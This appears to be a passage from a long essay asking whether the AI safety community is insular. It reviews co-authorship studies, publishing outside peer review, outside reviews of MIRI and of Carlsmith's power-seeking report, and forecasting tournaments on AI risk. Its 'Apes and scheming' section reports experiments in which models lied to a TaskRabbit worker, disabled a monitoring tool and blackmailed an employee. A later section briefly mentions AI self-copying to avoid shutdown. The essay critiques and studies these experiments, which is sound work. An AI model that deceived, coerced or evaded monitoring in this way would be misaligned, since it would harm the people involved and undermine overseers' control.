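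Conference proceedings are also a poor guide to the AI risk communities. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, blogs and company reports, where many members of those communities publish, and their keywords probably picked up engineers who work on robust image classifiers and have no ties to those communities. The boundary of the field is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Under that definition, the ethics papers are safety papers too, so there is no divide between the two groups to measure.

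A divide between two fields is weak evidence about how either one treats criticism. Cardiologists seldom write papers with psychiatrists, but that doesn't suggest that either group ignores criticism. Ethics researchers co-wrote within their own field nearly as much as safety researchers did. People also rarely co-write with someone who thinks their work is misguided, so a community could answer its critics diligently and still have an in-group co-authorship rate of 83%.

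AI safety and AI ethics research overlap more in subject matter than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Only the safety researchers wrote much about AI systems that improve themselves or collude, and only the ethics researchers wrote much about people who cannot appeal automated decisions.

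Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, and the safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. They acknowledge that part of this may only be because researchers in both fields now use AI writing tools that make their prose more uniform. But the safety papers would be unlikely to move in this direction if safety researchers ignored everyone else's concerns.

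### Ahmed's study of the community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, describes the community qualitatively. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators on the research.

An epistemic community is a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one such community around AI safety. They examined four ways its members build the community and produce its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

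They opened with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises that one community has informed her major personal and professional decisions and increasingly influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. The first half of this path resembles the one Banerjee described at Columbia.

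A forecast, a research paper and a prize-winning essay that agree may reflect one judgement rather than three if their writers all learned the subject on the same forum. Ahmed and her colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The study is descriptive and has no comparison group. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, out of their detailed analysis. Most academic fields also have mentors, prizes, meeting places and favourite questions, so readers can't tell from these four sites whether AI safety is more closed than, say, economics.

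Ahmed is also an open critic of the field, though that doesn't make her description of it wrong. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that "a pretty niche set of ideas" has come to occupy policymakers' imaginations. She objects that donors pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that around a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. If she is right about the newsrooms, the community's influence now depends partly on mass media, which Vaughan advised effective altruists to treat with caution.

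*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might turn out and what could go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected and thought the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Although 17 interviews can't establish how common each view is, they suggest that a shared culture leaves room for disagreement about central claims.

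### Publishing outside peer review

Many AI safety researchers publish without waiting for peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025, describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. The community the article criticises depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

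AI safety researchers post their work on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, or on LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Preprints are ordinary in machine learning, where even established researchers have largely given up on journals, but the forums are more distinctive. Transformer credits them with quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match. But to join the Alignment Forum, researchers must earn significant trust from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. New work there gets close scrutiny, mostly from people whom earlier members have approved.

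David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. In 2023 he listed the three reasons they tended to give:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
3. They were all too busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

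Only the first reason is plainly insularity. The second is a lack of training and the third is a matter of priorities, though people who valued outsiders' opinions more would probably have found the time. Krueger was summarising conversations, so his list doesn't show how common each reason was.

None of his three reasons is about fidelity, and Vaughan's model is no reason for researchers to avoid journals, since it favoured academia. MIRI's 2018 complaint about misread papers came closer to being such a reason, but MIRI was unusually secretive.

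The community has close social ties. Many of its members work in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, and Transformer reports that Bay Area safety researchers typically have friends, colleagues or partners at the AI companies or in their own office. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, found it much easier to take on someone he knew than "a random person from the internet". Choosing people they know saves researchers time, and people who share an office can criticise each other's work on the day they finish it. But they may find it awkward to say that a friend's whole project is a mistake.

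The separation has already wasted some of the field's effort. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts, ignored mainstream conferences and "rediscovered" existing methods. Such duplication wastes time but doesn't make anyone's claims false. The enthusiasm for the subject also had critics within AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, called it misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind announced in the week of the article that it was in effect pulling back from some of this work.

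*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. However, nine discussed their own limitations in some substance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the researchers are closed to doubt.

Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie classified them all himself. Even if a quarter of the field's papers had an outside check, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. A new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it is the first to report, so a fairer test would look for replications a few years after publication. The pilot also included no ordinary machine learning papers, which might have had no more outside checks.

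### Apes and scheming

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined and criticised safety researchers' experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

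The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia who had hoped for the same result, then documented every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. He might simply have learned that signing a lot brought food, a possibility most earlier researchers had not ruled out.

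Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the scheming research. In a famous anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out bots. Retellings often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

They also found that many studies lacked control conditions, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool in 8 out of 100 runs when its instructions give it a motive to do so. If it also disables the tool in 7 out of 100 runs without a motive, the model is probably just clumsy. The result is more worrying if it never does so without a motive.

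Another complaint was that the test scenarios were contrived. In one experiment, a model playing a company's assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and sometimes blackmailed him. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Such a result is evidence that a model can do something (capability), but much weaker evidence of how readily it would do so in ordinary use (propensity). Summerfield and colleagues also objected to sentences such as "models understand that they are scheming", because a model can play many roles, just as an actor can convincingly play a gangster without being one.

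They suggested insularity as a possible cause. They wrote that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community, many of whom already believed that very powerful AI was near, and they warned of researcher bias and groupthink. They did not compare these authors with researchers outside the community, so this part of the critique is an inference from who wrote the papers, whereas the missing controls are a fault regardless of authorship.

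The comparison with ape research is also evidence against the idea that a university setting would have prevented the mistakes. The ape researchers were academics, and leading academics shared their excitement. A former enthusiast corrected their mistakes by recording everything and counting it. Better methods probably matter more than where the research is done, although outsiders may be more willing to insist on such methods.

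One safety researcher, who had worked on four of the criticised studies, replied at length. He was glad that somebody had written the critique, and agreed that anecdotes can't establish how likely a behaviour is and that future work needed more rigour. But he distinguished studies that measure this likelihood, which need controls, from red-teaming, in which researchers look for a counterexample to the claim that a model always behaves well. A single failure refutes that claim, however artificial the scenario. He said the blackmail study was prominently described as a stress test.

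He rejected the complaint about mental language. He argued that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and goals, and that people mostly deal with one character, the default assistant. A commenter added that deception is hard to define without such language, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver does not believe. This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but a researcher who uses it still needs an experiment to distinguish a model that intends to deceive from one that makes mistakes.

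Animal research also shows the danger of too much scepticism. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recalls that twentieth-century scientists long refused to explain animal behaviour in terms of mental states, partly for fear of treating animals like people, but later found complex cognition in apes, crows and octopuses. A research community may see scheming too soon if it is inclined to expect it, or miss it if it finds the idea embarrassing.

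The reply is good evidence that people in the field could accept serious criticism of their methods. But Summerfield and colleagues had made their criticism fairly easy to accept, since they said they were demanding better science because the risks deserved to be taken seriously. Their criticism also concerned experiments published by mid-2025, and later experiments need to be judged on their own controls.

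### Academic dismissal, slow review and closed models

Safety researchers may have worked apart from academia because academics didn't want them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment and the people concerned with existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Her comparison suggests that both the community's ideas and its recruiting style put academics off.

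The timing supports this explanation. MIRI began its work outside universities in 2000, about 17 years before CEA adopted the fidelity model, so the model can't have caused the original separation. Someone who expects referees to dismiss a subject has little reason to learn how to write for them, which would help explain Krueger's second reason.

But academics never dismissed AI safety research entirely. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts over 8,000 signatures on an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and records the August 2016 opening of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. By 2021, AI safety workshops had become a regular part of the largest AI conferences, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021). Researchers could find an academic audience for at least the less alarming parts of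 their work.

Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong led established academics to think its users were very confident but knew little. Academics who judged AI safety research by the forum therefore had a reason to ignore the field, and safety researchers who felt ignored had more reason to stay on the forum. Outsiders can't easily tell which group withdrew first.

Peer review also has practical drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have handed the job to ChatGPT that a major conference, ICML, expanded its ethics statement to condemn the practice. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will be reluctant to spend months getting a paper through such review.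 That reluctance is sensible if the forecast is right, but skipping review removes one of the checks that might have exposed a mistaken forecast.

Companies had the most advanced models, and training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average computer science doctoral stipend was roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. These pressures also drew researchers with no interest in existential risk out of universities, so a safety researcher's move to a company is weak evidence of insularity.

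Researchers who moved to a company faced a different kind of control over publication. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said the bar for claims about how good AI would be was much lower than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they describe pressure against publishing alarming results, the opposite of what one would expect if insiders only rewarded each other's fears.

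Dismissal by academics, slow peer review and closed models explain most of how the separation began, but less of why it continued. By 2023 academics had become much more receptive, yet people were still telling Krueger that there was nobody new they wanted to talk to.

### Growth in universities and governments

Academic interest has since grown quickly. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, the number of conference papers on safety and ethics rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 count of 1,275 is incomplete because papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet in the official records. But these totals include ethics papers, and the conferences themselves also grew. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

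AI safety still has few academic institutions of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather the safety papers they studied from earlier surveys and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, because no peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, its second. The conference aimed to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, but they noted that even its call for papers tended to put the two in separate tracks.

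Some of the academic growth also depends on familiar donors. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on transformative AI, with recipients including universities, non-profits and individual researchers. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that everybody had a reason to take up mechanistic interpretability, because students needed advisers, funders needed recipients and there was free pizza. A tenured professor with a Coefficient grant can speak more freely than an employee whose whole organisation depends on one, but university research isn't automatically independent of its funders.

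Government money could do more to broaden the field by supporting researchers whom the movement's donors would not choose. Britain set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique while working there. Governments have also recruited from inside the community. Paul Christiano, whom Cremer had named among the figures members revered, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US government has been slower to provide research grants. Transformer reported that federal agencies had limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field still turned to donors who were already worried about AI.

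## What happened when outsiders examined the claims

Academics were slow to take up AI safety, but from 2016 onwards outsiders examined parts of the case for AI risk, usually because Open Philanthropy paid them to. Their reviews help test the charge that the community shielded its central claims. If social pressure was keeping members' estimates of the danger high, those estimates should fall once members seriously consider sceptics' arguments. If members and sceptics instead have different views of how the world works, neither side's estimates should change much.

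### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work on AI risk but found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate. In 2016 it asked the institute for its best recent results and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The other was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two outside computer scientists read each written paper. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

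Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. But the paper on self-reference impressed an outside reviewer, who estimated in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers was also impressed but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they did not expect real AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems.

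Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead. The grant was partly in recognition of MIRI's work on the problem when few others were working on it. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year, mainly because one highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed its work on logical uncertainty very positively. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

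One enthusiast can justify a grant if the funder is looking for a small chance of something extremely valuable. But the number of people who weren't enthusiastic matters too. If 20 qualified researchers each had only a 5% chance of loving the work, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would love it.

MIRI was less persuaded by the reviews. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded some weaknesses in the papers but defended the choice of problems. Before the reviews began, he had given an 80% chance that an outside reviewer of one paper would judge it bad or "meh". MIRI had also warned that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

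If MIRI was right about that, a lukewarm review is weak evidence that the work is poor. Suppose good work gets a lukewarm review 80% of the time and poor work 95% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the work is good should drop to about 46% after one lukewarm review, and to about 30% after five independent ones. MIRI could therefore reasonably discount one lukewarm review, but not five independent ones.

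The exercise shows that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, was willing to pay for unflattering opinions and publish them. However, the outside academics were asked to judge how sound, new, difficult and significant the mathematics was, not whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had already decided that AI risk was an outstanding cause, and it left its own advisers to judge whether the mathematics would make AI safer.

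### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy put that question to reviewers five years later. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, had written a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), on whether AI systems might take power from humanity. He divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

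1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand the strategic value of power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
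4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The format makes disagreement easy to locate, because a sceptic has to say which premise is too high.

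Carlsmith published twelve reviews on the forum CEA runs. An academic economist wrote another but declined to make it public. The table gives the reviewers' probabilities for three of the premises and for catastrophe by 2070. Some reviewers did not calculate the probability of catastrophe from the premises.

| Reviewer | Such AI is possible (1) | Safe systems much harder to build (3) | Humanity loses power (5) | Overall |
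|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | not given separately | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith himself | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
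| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | not given | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The twelve reviewers' median estimate was about 3%, and seven of them gave a lower estimate than Carlsmith. The highest estimate was nearly four million times the lowest. Well-known people in the movement also disagreed widely. Soares, who ran MIRI, thought catastrophe at least 190 times as likely as Garfinkel did. A community that enforced one opinion about AI would be unlikely to produce estimates this far apart. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and the sample was weighted towards people who already knew the arguments, so it can't show what most outsiders would have thought.

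Some reviewers thought the format pushed estimates down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called 5% "much too low". He objected to assuming that catastrophe requires many things to happen, when survival might require them instead. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, similarly wanted to ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

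The estimated risk depends heavily on whether one lists the steps required for catastrophe or those required for survival. If catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five steps and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. Both sets of numbers can seem moderate to the person who writes them. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%.

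Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, although most of the published reviewers gave lower estimates than his. Aschenbrenner had given only a 25% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070, but in 2024 he argued publicly that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Neither change is what one would expect if scrutiny were exposing a belief sustained only by group loyalty.

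### Superforecasters examine the same premises

Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with very accurate records in short-term forecasting tournaments, review Carlsmith's report and answer some related questions. The FTX Future Fund had started the project before the fund collapsed. Superforecasters have no special stake in AI risk, and a good record of forecasting elections or wars is a reason to take them seriously even if they know little about machine learning.

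Twenty-one superforecasters took part in the review. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compared their medians with his own figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Superforecasters in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
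| 2. Strong incentives to deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They accepted that dangerous systems would probably be possible, attractive and hard to make safe, but expected people to stop the damage from spreading. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2%, about 1/25 of Carlsmith's result, although they said 1% when asked directly. The fifth premise accounts for the largest part of the difference, as his figure there is eight times theirs. His figure for the last premise, which he considered as much a matter of ethics as of forecasting, is only 2.4 times theirs.

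Estimates this small are also sensitive to how the questions are worded. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% risk by 2200. The later date explains only some of the difference from 1%.

Carlsmith said he had moved his estimate somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he acknowledged that their lower numbers had to reduce his estimate if higher ones would have raised it.

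How far he should lower his estimate depends on what he expected. Suppose he began at 10%, thought there was a 30% chance that the superforecasters would give higher numbers than his, and would have risen to 16% if they had. His possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%, so on seeing lower numbers he should fall to about 7.4%. Someone who had been certain the numbers would be lower wouldn't need to change their estimate.

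### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, ran a larger test from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Each group made up roughly half of the 169 participants. They first made individual forecasts, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined mixed teams.

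The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They hoped this would encourage participants to understand opinions they didn't share.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

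Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion had not significantly changed either side's views. They thought this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants had been looking to confirm what they already believed. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

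This is one of the better pieces of evidence for insularity. Someone who mostly talks to worried people will tend to overestimate how common worry is. But people in general overestimate how many others agree with them, so the proponents' social circle may not have caused the mistake.

It is uncertain how much participants in the tournament tried to persuade each other, and a failure to persuade means less if they hardly tried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and treats its forecasts as a "gold standard" for biological catastrophes. But a participant who commented on Carlsmith's post wrote that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup. Another found it tedious to restate the same scepticism about extinction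 for one question after another.

The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, he asked whether the low forecasts should make him less worried. He also made the common mistake of treating Toby Ord's estimate as covering only extinction, which makes it look further from the participants' forecasts than it was.

### The adversarial collaboration

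The Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive discussion called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant about 31. The Institute reported the results in 2024.

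Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

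The strict definition was not the main reason for the gap. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median answers were 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought this far more likely than permanent ruin, but the two groups still disagreed strongly.

Misunderstanding also explains little of the disagreement, because the concerned group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of about 90%. They disagreed about how quickly very powerful systems would appear, how often these systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand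 years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Most of the disagreement was also about things nobody could check soon. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

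### What it means that so few people moved

The tournament results fit a difference in worldview better than groupthink, since the worried experts' estimates did not drop sharply when they met sceptics. The results of the adversarial collaboration mostly fit the same explanation. The concerned participants already understood the objections, which counts against the idea that they were worried only because nobody had shown them the other side. Their estimate fell from 25% to 20%. We would expect a fall if groupthink were involved, but this one was small.

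Part of that fall might have happened without any discussion. Organisers who choose people for their extreme answers will pick some who gave a more extreme answer than usual. Those people will tend to give a more moderate answer when asked again. This would lower the concerned group's estimates and raise the sceptics', as happened here.

Groupthink could also explain the stubbornness. People may hold on to a belief their friends and employer share, even after a few dozen hours with strangers, because the social pressure is still there afterwards. The sceptics could have been prone to groupthink too. Superforecasters learn to expect slow change because that is usually right, and those surrounded by others with the same habit might apply it too confidently to a new technology.

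These results are harder to interpret because of how participants were selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The experts were therefore partly insiders, and their higher estimates could reflect knowledge of AI, membership of the movement, or the fact that worried people tend to choose such work. The smaller project's organisers sought people who disagreed strongly, which excluded those with intermediate views, who might have been easier to persuade. Members of the movement who had been swayed by sceptical arguments years earlier were also less likely to be in the concerned group.

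These exercises tested whether confident people would give up their beliefs. A better test would examine how the community forms beliefs by randomly assigning newcomers either to the usual fellowship or to equally well-prepared cases from both sides, then comparing their estimates a year later.

### Progress beat most forecasts, but catastrophe is a separate question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported in 2025 that 38 of the tournament's 172 short-term questions had known outcomes. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had substantially outperformed educated members of the public. But the experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given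 a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

The groups were equally accurate on the resolved questions, so those results can't be used to decide which group to trust about extinction. The resolved questions also favour optimists about AI's abilities, because a forecast that AI won't do something by 2025 can be proved wrong as early as 2023, while a forecast that AI will do it by 2040 can't be proved wrong until 2040. Still, the underestimates were real, and later work found more. The Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to question experts regularly, and in 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

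In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To meet the definition, AI had to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the experts are still underestimating progress, these dates are probably too late.

None of these are forecasts of catastrophe, but Carlsmith's premises show how much a mistake about progress can change such a forecast. If every reviewer had been certain that the AI systems in his first premise would be possible by 2070, and had left the other probabilities alone, Garfinkel's estimate would have risen from 0.4% to about 1.4%, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%, and Wallace's from 2% to 17%. Thorstad's would have stayed below 0.0001% because he doubted almost all the later premises. Faster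 progress could also raise the later probabilities by leaving less time to prepare, but that needs a separate argument.

The Institute's chief executive similarly thought most forecasters had so far underestimated what AI could do, but found the evidence about their forecasts of adoption, social effects and risk less clear. He was also somewhat surprised that so few experts in industry and policy predicted the transformative effects that AI safety researchers and company leaders often discuss. The safety community's expectations therefore remained unusual, even though its members had predicted progress more accurately than many of their critics.

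### Endorsement from outside

By 2026 prominent scientists, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had publicly backed related concerns, as had more than 1,100 AI company employees. This weakens the claim that only insiders found the idea credible. Hinton and Bengio had built their careers and reputations outside the AI risk communities, and became publicly alarmed after seeing what recent systems could do. By Trammell's reasoning, such converts are better evidence than people who were worried from the start. The employees are a more mixed group, since AI companies had hired many people from those communities.

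Later support for a claim does not show that the earlier reasoning behind it was sound. Suppose a passenger predicts that a ship will sink because it left port on a Friday, and an engineer then finds a crack in the hull. The passenger's fear looks justified, but the day of departure is still a bad reason for it. Similarly, a scientist who worries about the huge models that companies train today can think Yudkowsky was right to be afraid and still reject his early story of a small team in a basement.
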